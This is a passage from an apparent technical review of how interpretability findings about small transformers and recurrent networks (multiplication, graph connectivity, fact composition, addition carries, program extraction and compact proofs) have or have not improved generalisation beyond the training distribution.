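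Researchers can also update an explanation when the inputs change. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (2026) tests this on a two-layer network whose inputs drift steadily away from the training distribution. A fixed explanation became less and less faithful, while an adapted one stayed almost as faithful as before. Adapting an explanation helps describe what a network is doing on new inputs, but it is less useful for predicting failures in advance if it requires those inputs first.

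Simplifications that don't depend on data avoid the sampling problem. One-hot attention stayed accurate on unseen bracket patterns where SVD failed, and the hobbyist correctly predicted trouble with doubled letters by reading a direct path through the weights. But one-hot attention was inaccurate on deeper strings, so a simplification that doesn't depend on data can still leave out something important.

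The remaining remedy is to state which inputs an explanation covers. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 to add three numbers between 1 and 10. Early layers kept the numbers separate and the last layer held the total. No informative explanation of the layers in between fitted every input, because the network seemed to add the first two numbers together for only some inputs. They therefore combined several explanations, using each for the inputs it fitted, and left the rest unexplained. At any required level of faithfulness, the combination covered more inputs than a single explanation. However, the task has only 1,000 possible inputs, so it can't show whether the same division would work for new kinds of input.

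Hadad and colleagues replace a list of tested inputs with a guarantee over a continuous region. For every input $z$ within a distance $\epsilon$ of some chosen examples, the circuit's output $f_C(z)$ must stay close to the network's output $f_G(z)$:

$$\lVert f_C(z)-f_G(z)\rVert\le\delta.$$

One method joins a copy of the circuit to the full network at the input and uses verification software to check that the two outputs never differ by more than $\delta$. On standard image models, the resulting circuits had much stronger guarantees than circuits found by sampling, which could stop matching the network after even infinitesimal changes to a picture. The guarantee is only that the circuit agrees with the network, so both may be wrong about the same picture. Like robustness proofs for image models, it also covers only small changes to known pictures.

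## Changing data, training or architecture once the cause of a failure is known

A diagnosis is easiest to act on before training, when the data, training objective and architecture can still be changed. Earlier examples gave mixed results. Adjusting the initial weights steered sorting models towards the solution that handles long lists, while a short context made the force readable in orbit models but reduced the accuracy of their forecasts. Researchers working on multiplication, graphs and chains of facts went further by trying to trace a specific failure to its cause and then remove it.

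### Multiplying four-digit numbers

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained a two-layer transformer with four heads per layer on about 80,000 products of two four-digit numbers. It got at most about 1% of whole answers right, although about 81% of individual digits were correct. Neither longer training nor a 12-layer model helped.

The same two-layer architecture got all 1,000 held-out products right when trained with a procedure called implicit chain-of-thought. At first, each training example includes the written working between the question and the answer. After each pass through the data, the researchers delete another eight tokens of the working, until the model has to go straight from the question to the answer. The architecture can therefore multiply, but ordinary training doesn't produce weights that do so.

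Bai and colleagues describe the task with a running sum for each column. Number the digits from the right, so that $a_0$ and $b_0$ are the units. If $r_{k-1}$ is the carry from the previous column, the running sum is

$$\hat c_k = \sum_{i+j=k} a_i b_j + r_{k-1}.$$

The answer's digit is the remainder when $\hat c_k$ is divided by 10, and the new carry is $\hat c_k/10$ rounded down. The columns for 12 × 34 are as follows.

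| Column $k$ | Products | Carry in | Running sum $\hat c_k$ | Digit | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 × 4 = 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 × 3 = 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The digits, read from the bottom row up, give 408. The middle columns are the hardest with four-digit numbers. Column 3, for example, adds four products and depends on six more through its carry. The model trained in the ordinary way soon learned the leftmost digit and the two rightmost, and later the third from the right, but never the four in between. Bai and colleagues conclude that training gets stuck in a solution that lacks the necessary links between distant digits.

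At most positions in the successful model, a first-layer head attends to a pair of digits, one from each number, and the result stays in the residual stream at that position. When the model is about to write a digit of the answer, second-layer heads attend to the positions that hold the pairs needed for that digit. For column 2, the pairs are $a_2b_0$, $a_1b_1$ and $a_0b_2$. The model stores the first pair at the position of $b_0$ and the other two at the position of $b_2$.

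An attention head that gives a share $\alpha$ of its attention to one digit and the rest to the other stores only a weighted sum, $\alpha A_i + (1-\alpha)B_j$, where $A_i$ and $B_j$ are the vectors it computes from the two digits. This sum identifies the pair. Bai and colleagues call these sums stored partial products, but the multiplication itself presumably happens in the MLPs.

Linear probes could read the running sum much more accurately from the successful model than from the failed one. The researchers therefore attached a linear output to two of the second-layer heads and trained it to report the running sum at each of the eight answer positions. If $z_k^h$ is the report from head $h$, the training loss becomes

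$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{\text{LM}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{2}\sum_{h}\frac{1}{8}\sum_{k=0}^{7}\left(z_k^h-\hat c_k\right)^2,$$

where $\mathcal L_{\text{LM}}$ is the ordinary loss for predicting tokens and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the addition. With this loss and no written working, the two-layer model reached 99% accuracy. Its attention patterns resembled those of the model trained with written working, although one head now attended to all the necessary digits at once.

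This is a large improvement, but all the reported tests use four-digit numbers, so it has not been shown outside the training distribution. There is also reason to expect trouble with longer numbers. The largest possible running sum rises from 350 for four-digit numbers to 710 for eight-digit numbers, so the model would have to represent values it had never represented before. It would also need to store 64 products instead of 16, at positions that training had not assigned to them.

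The analysis came before the remedy, but some of its findings could have been obtained without it. The running sum is standard school arithmetic, and counting errors by column would have shown which digits the model got wrong. Examining the model's internals added evidence that a working model represents this sum, and suggested where in the network to supervise it. Implicit chain-of-thought was slightly more accurate and didn't require this knowledge, though it needed written working for every training example. Bai and colleagues do not report results from supervising a different quantity or different heads, so it is unclear how much the choice of location mattered.

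### Deciding whether two nodes are connected

A graph is a set of nodes, some of them joined by edges. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer transformers to decide, for every pair of nodes, whether a path links them. After training on a billion random 20-node graphs, the models labelled almost every new random graph perfectly. They labelled almost no graphs perfectly when the 20 nodes formed two separate chains, or two separate clusters, each with an edge between every pair of its nodes. Neither a wide search over training settings nor adding layers helped.

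The researchers looked for the cause by analysing a simplified architecture, the Disentangled Transformer, in which each layer appends its output to the residual stream instead of adding it. The input is a matrix $A$ with 1s on the diagonal and wherever an edge joins two nodes. An entry of $A^k$ is positive exactly when a path of at most $k$ steps links the two nodes. An attention layer multiplies together three copies of its input, one each for the query, key and value. One layer can therefore compute $A^3$, two can compute $A^9$, and $L$ layers can detect paths of up to $3^L$ steps.

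Ye and colleagues proved that this is a sharp limit. With suitable weights, an $L$-layer model is perfect on every graph whose diameter (the greatest number of steps needed between any two connected nodes) is at most $3^L$, but with any non-negative weights it fails on some sufficiently large graph of diameter $3^L + 1$. Trained models reached the same limit even though training did not force their weights to be non-negative. Two-layer models were reliable for nodes up to nine steps apart and three-layer models up to 27. An ordinary two-layer transformer was also reliable only up to nine.

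The ends of a 10-node chain are nine steps apart, so the two-layer models had enough capacity for the chains they failed on. They failed because training can also reward a second method. Under a symmetry that the trained models approximately satisfied, the weights split into a part that computes powers of $A$ and a part that uses only the number of neighbours each node has. The second part predicts that two nodes with many neighbours are connected. This is usually right on random graphs, but in two separate clusters of 10, every node has nine neighbours, so the heuristic wrongly connects the clusters.

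In a chain of five nodes, the first and fourth are three steps apart, so $A^3$ in a one-layer model gives them a positive score. The first and fifth are four steps apart and get zero. If the training label for that pair is "connected", only the neighbour-counting part can reduce the loss, so training strengthens it. Training on graphs with unconnected parts weakens it, because counting neighbours treats nodes with no path between them as connected. Whether training favours the $A^3$ part or the neighbour-counting part depends on how many connected pairs in the training data are too far apart for the model.

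The remedy is to leave graphs that exceed the model's capacity out of the training data. In a one-layer model, this raised the path-computing part's share of the weights, measured by squared size, to nearly 100%. An ordinary two-layer transformer trained only on random graphs of diameter nine or less generalised to the chains and did better on the clusters. Including a small proportion of graphs above capacity did no harm. When the limit was set too low, at diameter two, one-layer models learned to handle short chains but not longer ones within their capacity.

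Here the diagnosis led to a specific change, with a threshold that would have been hard to guess, and the change improved results on graphs unlike those in training. But the diagnosis came mainly from mathematical analysis of a simplified proxy and was then confirmed in trained weights, so it is only partly a success for reverse-engineering. Although a two-layer model can now handle unfamiliar graph shapes, it still cannot reliably connect nodes 10 steps apart, because the change did not increase its capacity.

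The explanation does not easily account for the failure of deeper models. A three-layer model can follow paths of up to 27 steps, and connecting two nodes in a 20-node graph never takes more than 19, so the model never encounters a graph beyond its capacity. By the simple version of the argument, it should have learned the correct method. Ye and colleagues reply that models also need training graphs at the limit of their capacity, and 20-node graphs are too small to provide these for three layers. That is consistent with the one-layer results, but it means that avoiding over-long graphs is not enough.

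The study does not compare the limit on diameter with the most obvious alternative, adding some chains and clusters to the training data. Adding rare cases was the best remedy for transformers that had to remember a single bit. Unlike the limit on diameter, however, it requires knowing which unusual graphs the model will be given.

### Combining two facts

A model that has learned "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964" may still be unable to say when Barack's wife was born without writing out the intermediate step. Michelle, the entity that links the two facts, is called the bridge. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* by training an eight-layer transformer on 40,000 invented facts about 2,000 entities. The training data included every fact on its own and questions that combine two facts, but a randomly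 chosen 5% of the facts never appeared in those questions.

When the model had fitted its training data, it correctly answered at most 9.2% of new questions about 95% of the facts. After about 50 times as many steps, it answered nearly all of them correctly, a delayed improvement known as grokking. Accuracy on questions that combine facts from the other 5% was still zero after two million steps.

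Wang and colleagues traced the computation with activation patching and the logit lens, which converts an intermediate vector into a token prediction as if it were the final output. The lower layers look up the first fact and store the bridge entity in the middle of the network, and the upper layers then look up the second fact. Because the layers have separate weights, a fact used as a second step needs its own copy in the upper layers, and nothing in training favors storing that copy if the fact is never used that way. On the questions the network failed, its middle layer still held the right bridge entity, so the fault lay in the second lookup.

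Like Varma and colleagues, Wang and colleagues attribute the grokking to weight decay, which favours the more efficient solution. In one setting, memorisation would require storing 342,000 combined answers as well as the individual facts, while the two-step method needs at most two copies of the 38,000 facts involved. But a second copy of the unused 5% would not reduce training error, so weight decay discourages the model from storing it.

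A second task tests this explanation. The same kind of network had to judge which of two entities had the higher value of an attribute, such as age, and it did generalise to facts it had never used in a comparison. It looks up both facts in parallel in the lower layers, so it needs only one copy of each.

Based on this explanation, Wang and colleagues made the last four layers reuse the weights of the first four, so that the lower and upper layers could share what they store. The model began to answer the out-of-distribution questions it had always failed, though it learned to do so much more slowly than it learned the familiar kind. Larger models and larger datasets had not produced this gain. The Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly, was already several years old, so the analysis Wang and colleagues had done gave them a reason to choose an existing design.

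*Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) confirmed the benefit of sharing weights in models that apply one block of four layers several times. With one pass through the block, the model is an ordinary transformer, and it failed completely on the unused facts. With two passes it learned to combine them after about 7,000 epochs, and with four passes after about 2,000. An ordinary eight-layer transformer, which does as much computation as two passes, also failed completely, so the improvement came from sharing weights rather than from depth.

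### Why sharing weights was not enough

*DiscoLoop* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used a harder version of the task, with two separate groups of 500 entities. The model learned 5,000 individual facts about each group, but its training included questions that combined facts only for the first group. A looped transformer, which passes its vectors through the same layers twice, answered 71.1% of new questions about the first group correctly, but only 8.3% of those about the second.

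The researchers used the logit lens to decode the first pass's output vector, which is the input to the second pass. The decoded vector gave the correct bridge entity a probability of almost 1 for both groups. The model could also recall every individual fact in a single pass. The second step usually failed even though the model seemed able to do both steps.

The difficulty was the form in which the bridge entity reached the layers on the second pass. On the first pass, the layers received each token's clean embedding. On the second, they received a vector whose cosine similarity to the bridge entity's embedding averaged 0.33 for the first group and 0.27 for the second. At a cosine of 0.27, only about 7% of the vector's squared length lies along the embedding. Entities in the second group had never served as bridges in training, so training had not pushed these vectors closer to their embeddings.

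Fu and colleagues tested this by altering a trained model between the two passes, at the one position where the bridge should appear. They replaced the vector $h$ with

$$(1-\alpha)\,h+\alpha\,e,$$

where $e$ is the normalised embedding of the token that the logit lens ranks highest. With $\alpha = 0.1$, accuracy on the second group rose from 8.3% to 25.9%. With $\alpha$ at about 0.5, it was close to 100%, without any retraining. Accuracy on the first group also approached 100%, so a developer could have found a good value of $\alpha$ from familiar questions alone.

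The researchers then built the correction into a new architecture, also called DiscoLoop, which adds a decoded embedding to the vector at every position after each pass. It reached near-perfect accuracy on symbolic and synthetic-language versions of the task in substantially fewer training steps than ordinary looped models. This is a strong example of a finding that improved robustness, because the researchers found a fault inside a failing network, showed by intervention that correcting it restored the behaviour, and used that result to design a better model.

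In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found another limit of shared weights when they fine-tuned trained models on 2,000 new facts. The models could immediately use a new fact as the first step of a question, but not as the second, even when they had recovered the right bridge entity. The mismatch that Fu and colleagues found might explain this, because fine-tuning presents a new fact with the entity's clean embedding, whereas a two-step question supplies the altered vector. Applying the same blend to these models would test this explanation.

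He and colleagues also achieved the original improvement by adding combined questions to the training data in which the 5% of facts appeared as both first and second steps. The model then solved the test questions within 300,000 training steps instead of about a million, using the same internal route to the answer. These facts no longer count as unfamiliar in the original sense, because training had combined them with others. Still, for a developer who can generate such questions, this is simpler than waiting for the model to grok.

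The kind of data mattered. When He and colleagues added the facts only as second steps, the model was still accurate on the original test but did not recover the bridge entity in its middle layers. After fine-tuning, it memorised the new facts but could not combine them with old ones. The two models had similar scores but had again learned different mechanisms, and the difference affected their answers only when the facts changed.

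### A design that came before its explanation

In *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning*, Altabaa, Chen and colleagues (2025) achieved a larger extrapolation with the steps in a different order. Their models receive a list of equations in arithmetic modulo 23 and must work out every variable. For example, given $x_7 = 20$, $x_{42} = 2$ and $x_{23} = x_7 + x_{42}$, a model must find that $x_{23} = 22$, which later equations may use. The researchers trained the models on problems with up to 32 variables and tested them on problems with up to 128. An answer counted as correct only if every value was right.

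A transformer that learned to write out its intermediate steps was nearly perfect within the training range and still worked on slightly larger problems of about 40 variables, but its performance fell rapidly beyond that. The new design has four parts.

1. The model applies the same block of layers repeatedly, with more passes for problems that have longer chains of dependent equations.
2. After pass $t$, the training loss checks every variable that $t$ steps are enough to compute.
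3. After each pass, the model converts its internal state into discrete symbols, such as a variable's name and value, and embeds them afresh for the next pass.
4. During training, the researchers occasionally corrupt a stored value, so that the model learns to correct mistakes.

With all four, the model was nearly perfect at every size tested. With only the first two, it beat the model that wrote out its working, but its accuracy slowly declined as problems grew. Altabaa and colleagues attribute the decline to small errors that build up from pass to pass, which the discrete symbols remove.

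The researchers examined how a trained model worked only after designing it. First-layer heads copy the names of the variables in an equation, and second-layer heads use those names to find the values in earlier equations. The MLP then adds the values with sines and cosines, much as the modular addition networks do. The heads search by name and relative position, which work the same way in a list of any length. This plausibly explains why the model succeeds on large problems, but the finding did not contribute to the design.

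The design also depends on much outside knowledge. Training requires the correct value of every intermediate variable, and someone has to set the number of passes to suit the structure of the problem. The published results use the best configuration found in a search for each method, so they show what the design can achieve more than how a typical run would perform.

The third part is close to the correction in DiscoLoop, which appeared nine months later. Both supply a clean embedding to make up for a noisy internal vector before the next pass, but DiscoLoop also keeps the original vector and learns from final answers without supervised intermediate values. One team thus reached the central idea from a general concern about accumulating errors, before another found the specific fault by looking inside a network. The second team's analysis explained more precisely why the idea works and showed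 that correcting a single position was enough.

### Methods that never open the model

Some of the best-known improvements in length generalisation also came from reasoning about the task, not from reverse-engineering a network. Position coupling and Abacus embeddings, both introduced in 2024, help transformers add long numbers by changing how they label positions. Ordinary labels count tokens from the start of the input, so a digit's label depends on the lengths of the numbers around it. The two methods instead label digits by their place within a number, so that digits in the same column share a label, much as people line up columns when adding by hand. Training also shifts the labels by random amounts, so that the model is trained on labels it will need for longer numbers. Models trained in these ways can add numbers several times longer than any in their training data.

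Fan and colleagues had already shown that looping a transformer improves length generalisation on tasks such as binary addition, according to Kohli and colleagues. Fan and colleagues matched the number of passes to each problem's difficulty, which users may not know in advance. Kohli and colleagues instead varied the number of passes at random during training and increased it at test time. Their models could then follow longer chains of facts than any in training. Too many passes made the answers worse, a problem they call overthinking, and this limited performance on very long chains.

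These results show that large gains outside the training distribution do not require mechanistic interpretability. They cannot show which approach is better, because adding longer numbers, recognising unfamiliar graphs and combining unused facts each require a different kind of generalisation. Published successes are also weak evidence of how often either approach fails, since diagnoses that lead to no improvement and position labels that do not help are equally unlikely to be published.

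The two approaches overlap, because both relied on people who already knew a correct method. The designers of position labels knew how to add in columns, and the researchers studying multiplication and graph connectivity knew a correct algorithm for each task. Internal evidence helped these researchers work out which part of the algorithm a network lacked, or which competing method it had learned. Such evidence may prevent many failed experiments when several remedies look equally reasonable. It would be harder to use on a task where nobody knows what the network should compute.

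Multiplication would be a good task for comparing these remedies directly. Researchers could train the same small transformer with the running-sum loss, the gradually removed working, or labels based on place value, using equal compute and several seeds for each. Testing on numbers of five to eight digits would show whether the remedy derived from the network's internals works on longer inputs, and whether it works better than the other two.

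## Editing trained models, extracting programs and proving bounds

Developers who receive a trained network often can't change its data or architecture and retrain it. If they understand the network, they can still edit it, copy part of it into another network, rewrite it as ordinary code, or prove a limit on how often it makes mistakes.

### Removing features a classifier should not use

The clearest gain from an edit comes from a small language model rather than one trained on an algorithmic task. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used the internal activations of Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters, to train a classifier to tell whether a biography describes a professor or a nurse. All the professors in the training set were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could fit the labels equally well by using gender or profession.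 The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. In the group it handled worst, the classifier got 24.4% right, below the 50% expected from guessing.

To find out what the classifier relied on, Marks and colleagues split the activations into features that people can interpret more easily than single neurons. A sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained for this purpose, rewrites an activation vector $x$ as

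$$x = \sum_i f_i v_i + b + \varepsilon,$$

where each $v_i$ is a fixed direction, $f_i$ is the strength of that feature on the current input, $b$ is a constant and $\varepsilon$ is whatever the features miss. There are 64 times as many features as entries in $x$, but only a few are active at once.

The researchers then estimated how much each feature affects the classifier's loss $m$. Setting every feature to zero in turn would take too long, so they used the slope of the loss, which gives an approximate effect of

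$$-f_i\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial f_i}.$$

The slope can change as the feature shrinks, so they combined slopes measured at several points between the feature's original value and zero. This left 67 influential features. They judged whether each one was related to profession by looking at the passages that activated it most strongly and the words it made more or less likely. They considered 55 features irrelevant, including some that promote language associated with women, and set all 55 to zero. As an optional last step, they trained the edited classifier further on the original biased data. They call the method SHIFT.

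| Method | Accuracy on profession | Accuracy in worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with further training | 93.1% | 89.0% |
| Removing 55 neurons chosen with balanced data | 75.5% | 41.5% |
| Removing 55 features chosen with balanced data | 88.5% | 62.9% |
| Training on balanced data | 93.0% | 91.9% |

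Concept bottleneck probing, the main competing method, gives a classifier only a list of scores for how closely a text matches various concepts. The last three rows use labelled examples that SHIFT does not use, such as biographies of male nurses. Choosing features by human judgement gave better results in the worst group than choosing them with those examples, and SHIFT with further training came close to training on balanced data. After the further training, which could have restored the reliance on gender, the classifier's answers matched gender only 52% of the time, compared with 87.4% originally. The edit had evidently removed most of what the classifier could use to infer gender.

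This is good evidence that understanding a model can improve its performance under a shift in distribution, because the finding came before the improvement and the researchers measured the gain on groups absent from training. But the main comparison leaves out a simpler remedy, deleting names, pronouns and other gendered words from the biographies before training. That remedy requires the same judgement that gender is irrelevant, but it doesn't need an autoencoder. The comparison also lacks a control that removes 55 of the 67 features at random.

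Marks and colleagues present SHIFT as a way to remove unwanted signals that nobody has identified in advance. Their experiment tests this only weakly because they built the dataset around gender and judged the features themselves. The method also cannot remove anything in the remainder $\varepsilon$, which accounted for 1–15% of the variance in the activations. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) later used both general and specialised autoencoders to map a biography classifier built on the same language model. Its circuits still allow for influential components that neither kind of autoencoder captures.

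### Carries that random tests miss

A network can also fail because it lacks a step, and removing features won't fix that. Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, found such a gap in a one-layer transformer that adds five-digit numbers. It writes the answer from left to right, so it has to work out carries from columns it hasn't written yet. For a middle digit of the answer, one attention head handles the sum in that column, a second checks whether the next column to the right produces a carry or adds up to exactly 9, and the third checks whether the column after that produces a carry.

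A column that adds up to 9 produces no carry of its own but passes on any carry it receives. In 45 + 55, the carry passes through one such column, and the network can still get the sum right. In 445 + 555, it passes through two, and no head checks the column where it starts. Quirke and Barez predicted from their analysis that the network would do badly on such sums, then confirmed it by experiment.

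In random five-digit sums, a carry passes through at least two neighbouring columns about 1.35% of the time. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2024) tested a reproduction of the one-layer model on a million questions, and it got 1.26% wrong. If those questions were uniformly random, failure on these carries could explain nearly all the errors. Someone who knew only that the model was 98.7% accurate might have attributed the errors to chance.

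Longer cascades are much harder to find by random testing. In 5,555,555,555 + 4,444,444,448, the carry passes through nine columns. The digits in a random column add up to 9 one time in 10, and those in the last column produce a carry 45% of the time. Only about one random ten-digit sum in 2.2 billion therefore has this form, so a million random questions would almost certainly include none.

Quirke and colleagues altered 60% of their training data to make cascades and other difficult cases more common. More cascades sped up training but did not lower the final loss, and neither did extra heads in a single layer. The smallest design that worked had two layers with three heads each. The researchers then worked out how their accurate models handle carries. Each column gets the value 1 if its digits add up to 10 or more, 0 if they add up to 8 or less, and U, for uncertain, if they add up to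 9. The rightmost column never receives a carry, so a 9 there counts as 0. A simple rule combines the values from left to right:

$$T(X,Y)=\begin{cases} Y & \text{if } X = U\\ X & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

For 555 + 448, the values are U, U and 1. The first two combine to give U, and combining that with the third gives 1, so the answer starts with 1.

Of 46 models trained on addition, subtraction or both, 29 made fewer than ten mistakes in a million questions. An automated search found components for every step of the algorithm in all 27 of these that could add. In four models studied more closely, using activation patching to change the deciding carry flipped exactly the digit it should affect. The researchers also tested a five-digit adder with only 48 of its 152 components intact. The model retained 94% of its accuracy when they replaced the other components' values with averages,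 but only 62% when they used values from other inputs. Keeping a random set of 48 components preserved none of the accuracy.

These results show better reliability on rare cases within the training range, but the tests do not include numbers longer than those in training. The diagnosis helped, although someone familiar with addition might have guessed without it that long carries would cause trouble.

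### Reusing a verified adder

Quirke and colleagues tried to build a larger network around a part that someone had already checked. They copied an accurate adder's weights into a larger model, then trained it on 80% subtraction and 20% addition. The table compares the results, in mistakes per million questions, with those of models of the same size trained from scratch, with one run of each kind.

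| Digits | From scratch, addition | From scratch, subtraction | Copied adder, addition | Copied adder, subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| 8 | 0 | 7 | 50 | 1,196 |
| 9 | 1 | 33 | 1 | 4 |
| 11 | 0 | 13 | 11,066 | 1,120 |

Copying the adder gave no consistent advantage. The 11-digit model with the copied adder got more than 1% of its additions wrong, while an 11-digit model trained only on addition made two mistakes in a million. Further training had evidently damaged the adder. Restoring its original weights every 100 steps to protect it also lowered accuracy. A six-digit model trained this way got 3,120 of every million subtractions wrong.

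Further training also changes what the copied components do. In one model, 42 of the 48 copied components still helped with addition, and 40 helped with subtractions that have a positive answer. Components that had only added two digits typically learned to subtract them too. The original verification therefore doesn't cover the larger model, and an engineer would have to repeat it after training.

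### From recurrent networks to code

Rather than repair a network, researchers can extract its algorithm as a program and use that instead. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, automated this for recurrent networks, whose hidden state $h$ and output $y$ follow from the inputs $x$:

$$h_i = f(h_{i-1}, x_i), \qquad y_i = g(h_i).$$

1. The method, called MIPS, searches for a very small network that solves the task perfectly on test data.
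2. It rewrites the weights in a simpler equivalent form and rounds any that lie within 0.01 of a whole number.
3. It groups the hidden states into clusters and looks for whole numbers or bits behind them. States at 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, for example, differ by multiples of 1.5, so they can stand for 1, 2, 4 and 5.
4. The functions $f$ and $g$ are now lookup tables. MIPS searches for short formulas that reproduce them and writes the result as Python code.

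The hidden states of a network that adds binary numbers formed four clusters, which together encode an output bit and a carry bit. The extracted program adds each pair of input bits to the carry, outputs 1 if the total is odd, and carries 1 if the total is greater than 1. This is the usual method of adding by columns.

A recurrent network could learn all 62 tasks perfectly, and MIPS produced correct programs for 32 of them. It failed on balanced brackets and on addition modulo 4 to 8. It also failed when a network had to find the most frequent number in a list, because the network stored a continuous quantity that did not fall into clusters.

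A program extracted from a network can give correct answers on inputs where the network fails. Suppose a network keeps a running total but multiplies the old total by 0.999 at each step instead of 1. After 20 steps the first number still counts for 98% of its value, but after 1,000 steps it counts for only 37%. MIPS would round the weight to 1, and the program would keep an exact total for as long as it ran. On long inputs the program would solve the task better than the network does, but it would describe the network less faithfully.

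For the binary adder, Michaud and colleagues also used Dafny, a language for writing programs together with proofs about them, to prove that the extracted program correctly adds binary numbers of any length, including numbers longer than those tested. The proof makes a system that runs this program more reliable, but it does not make the original network more reliable.

Binary addition is also a task that any programmer could have coded by hand. Extraction would be more valuable for tasks where nobody knows an algorithm. It might still be possible to prove the extracted program correct, but only if people could state what counts as a right answer.

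### From transformers to code

Some transformers are designed to be converted into programs. In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) trained modified transformers whose discrete representations and attention patterns make them easier to turn into code. Lai-Dang, Kang and Son (2025) and Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) developed similar designs. If the conversion is exact, the program fails on the same inputs as the network, so any gain in reliability must come from the modified design or from a person correcting the code.

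*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for translating ordinary transformers into RASP. The operations of this programming language correspond to those of a transformer, such as selecting earlier positions and combining the information there. The method gives each path through the network its own variable. The translation is exact if a linear function can replace each normalisation step, but a four-layer model that finds the most frequent character in a string becomes a program of 16,201,616 lines.

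The researchers then remove lines that have little effect on the output and replace learned matrices with simple operations where they can. Only three lines remain in this example. The program calculates each character's share of the string and gives the highest score to the most common one. In another program, which sorts numbers, attention gives more weight to numbers slightly larger than the current one, and a later step picks the strongest candidate. Gatmiry and colleagues had proposed that their single-stage sorting models divide the work in a similar way, although those models failed on longer lists.

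Huang and colleagues trained their models on inputs of length up to about 50 and tested them on lengths 51 to 150. An extraction counted as a success if the program matched all the network's predictions on at least 90% of inputs of length up to 150.

| Tasks | Networks generalised to longer inputs | Programs extracted from those networks | Networks did not generalise | Programs extracted from those networks |
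|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

This supports the idea that transformers handle longer inputs when they have learned a short program. But the method can't predict which networks will handle them, because the extraction uses those longer inputs. The test also rules out programs that correct their networks' errors. If a network fails at length 120, a program that gives the right answers there won't match it.

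Huang and colleagues also tried matching programs to networks on the training lengths alone. This produced programs for some of the networks that did not generalise, but those programs may disagree with the networks on longer inputs. The researchers consider this a drawback because such a program cannot explain why the network fails. The disagreement could help a developer who only needs right answers, if the program is right where the two differ.

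Replacing a good network with its program can also introduce errors, because the 90% threshold allows a program to disagree with a perfect network on one input in ten. The programs also use softmax to combine information, so a program that keeps the network's attention scores can have the same dilution of attention on long inputs.

### How understanding shortens a proof

Researchers can also prove properties of the network itself. The simplest way is to run it on every input, which takes only 12,769 runs for addition modulo 113. The task of finding the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63 has 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible inputs, and with ten numbers there are more than a billion billion.

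*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross and colleagues, 2024) uses one-layer transformers without MLPs, trained to find the largest of $K$ numbers, to test whether understanding a network allows a shorter proof. A simplified example shows how it can. Suppose a network's only head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Let $\delta$ be the smallest gap between the attention score of the largest number and that of any smaller number. However many smaller numbers the list contains, the largest then receives at least

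$$\alpha = \frac{e^{\delta}}{e^{\delta}+K-1}$$

of the attention. If attending only to the largest number would put the right answer ahead by $c$, and attending only to the others could put it behind by at most $d$, the answer is certain to be right whenever

$$\alpha c - (1-\alpha)d > 0.$$

For a list of four numbers with $\delta = 3$ and $c = d = 5$, the largest number gets at least 87% of the attention and the right answer leads by at least 3.7. One calculation therefore covers every list with the same largest number and last number, the last being the position from which the head attends. To find the worst case, a verifier has to consider 64³, or 262,144, combinations of the last number, the largest number and one distracting number, however long the list is.

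The shorter proof may miss some correct answers. If $\delta$ is 1, the same calculation gives a lead of −0.25, so the proof fails. The network may still get nearly all these lists right, because few of them contain three copies of the most distracting number. A longer proof could treat different kinds of list separately and give a bound closer to the true accuracy. Running the network on every input gives the exact accuracy but uses no understanding of how the network works.

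Gross and colleagues found preliminary evidence that understanding a model better leads to shorter proofs, and that the tightness of a bound can indicate how faithful an explanation is. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general procedure, which turns an explanation and the network's weights into a program that calculates a worst-case bound. If the proof is sound, the bound holds even when the explanation is wrong, though it may be useless. This is an advantage over faithfulness scores, which can look good even when the explanation is wrong.

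The main obstacle is the many small effects that an explanation leaves out. Suppose 100 of them can each change the right answer's lead by 0.01 in either direction. If their signs are random, they typically add up to about 0.1, so a network with a lead of 0.5 is almost always right. But a worst-case proof has to allow for all 100 reducing the lead, by a total of 1, which is more than the lead itself. Gross and colleagues suggest guarantees based on typical behaviour instead, but these would give up certainty about the worst case.

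They also could not shorten the part of the proof about what the head copies by much. Their networks had no MLPs, which perform much of the computation in networks that do modular addition.

### Explaining the MLP in modular addition

The original account of the Fourier algorithm did not explain how the MLP produces the required scores. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip and colleagues, 2024) points out that Zhong and colleagues described the MLP's behaviour by running it on every input, which does not make a proof any shorter. Yip and colleagues instead interpret the MLP as carrying out numerical integration, in which a sum of many small contributions approximates the area under a curve. An identity shows how this can work:

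$$\int_0^{2\pi}\text{ReLU}\big(\cos(u+\phi)\big)\cos(v+2\phi)\,d\phi=\tfrac{2}{3}\cos(2u-v).$$

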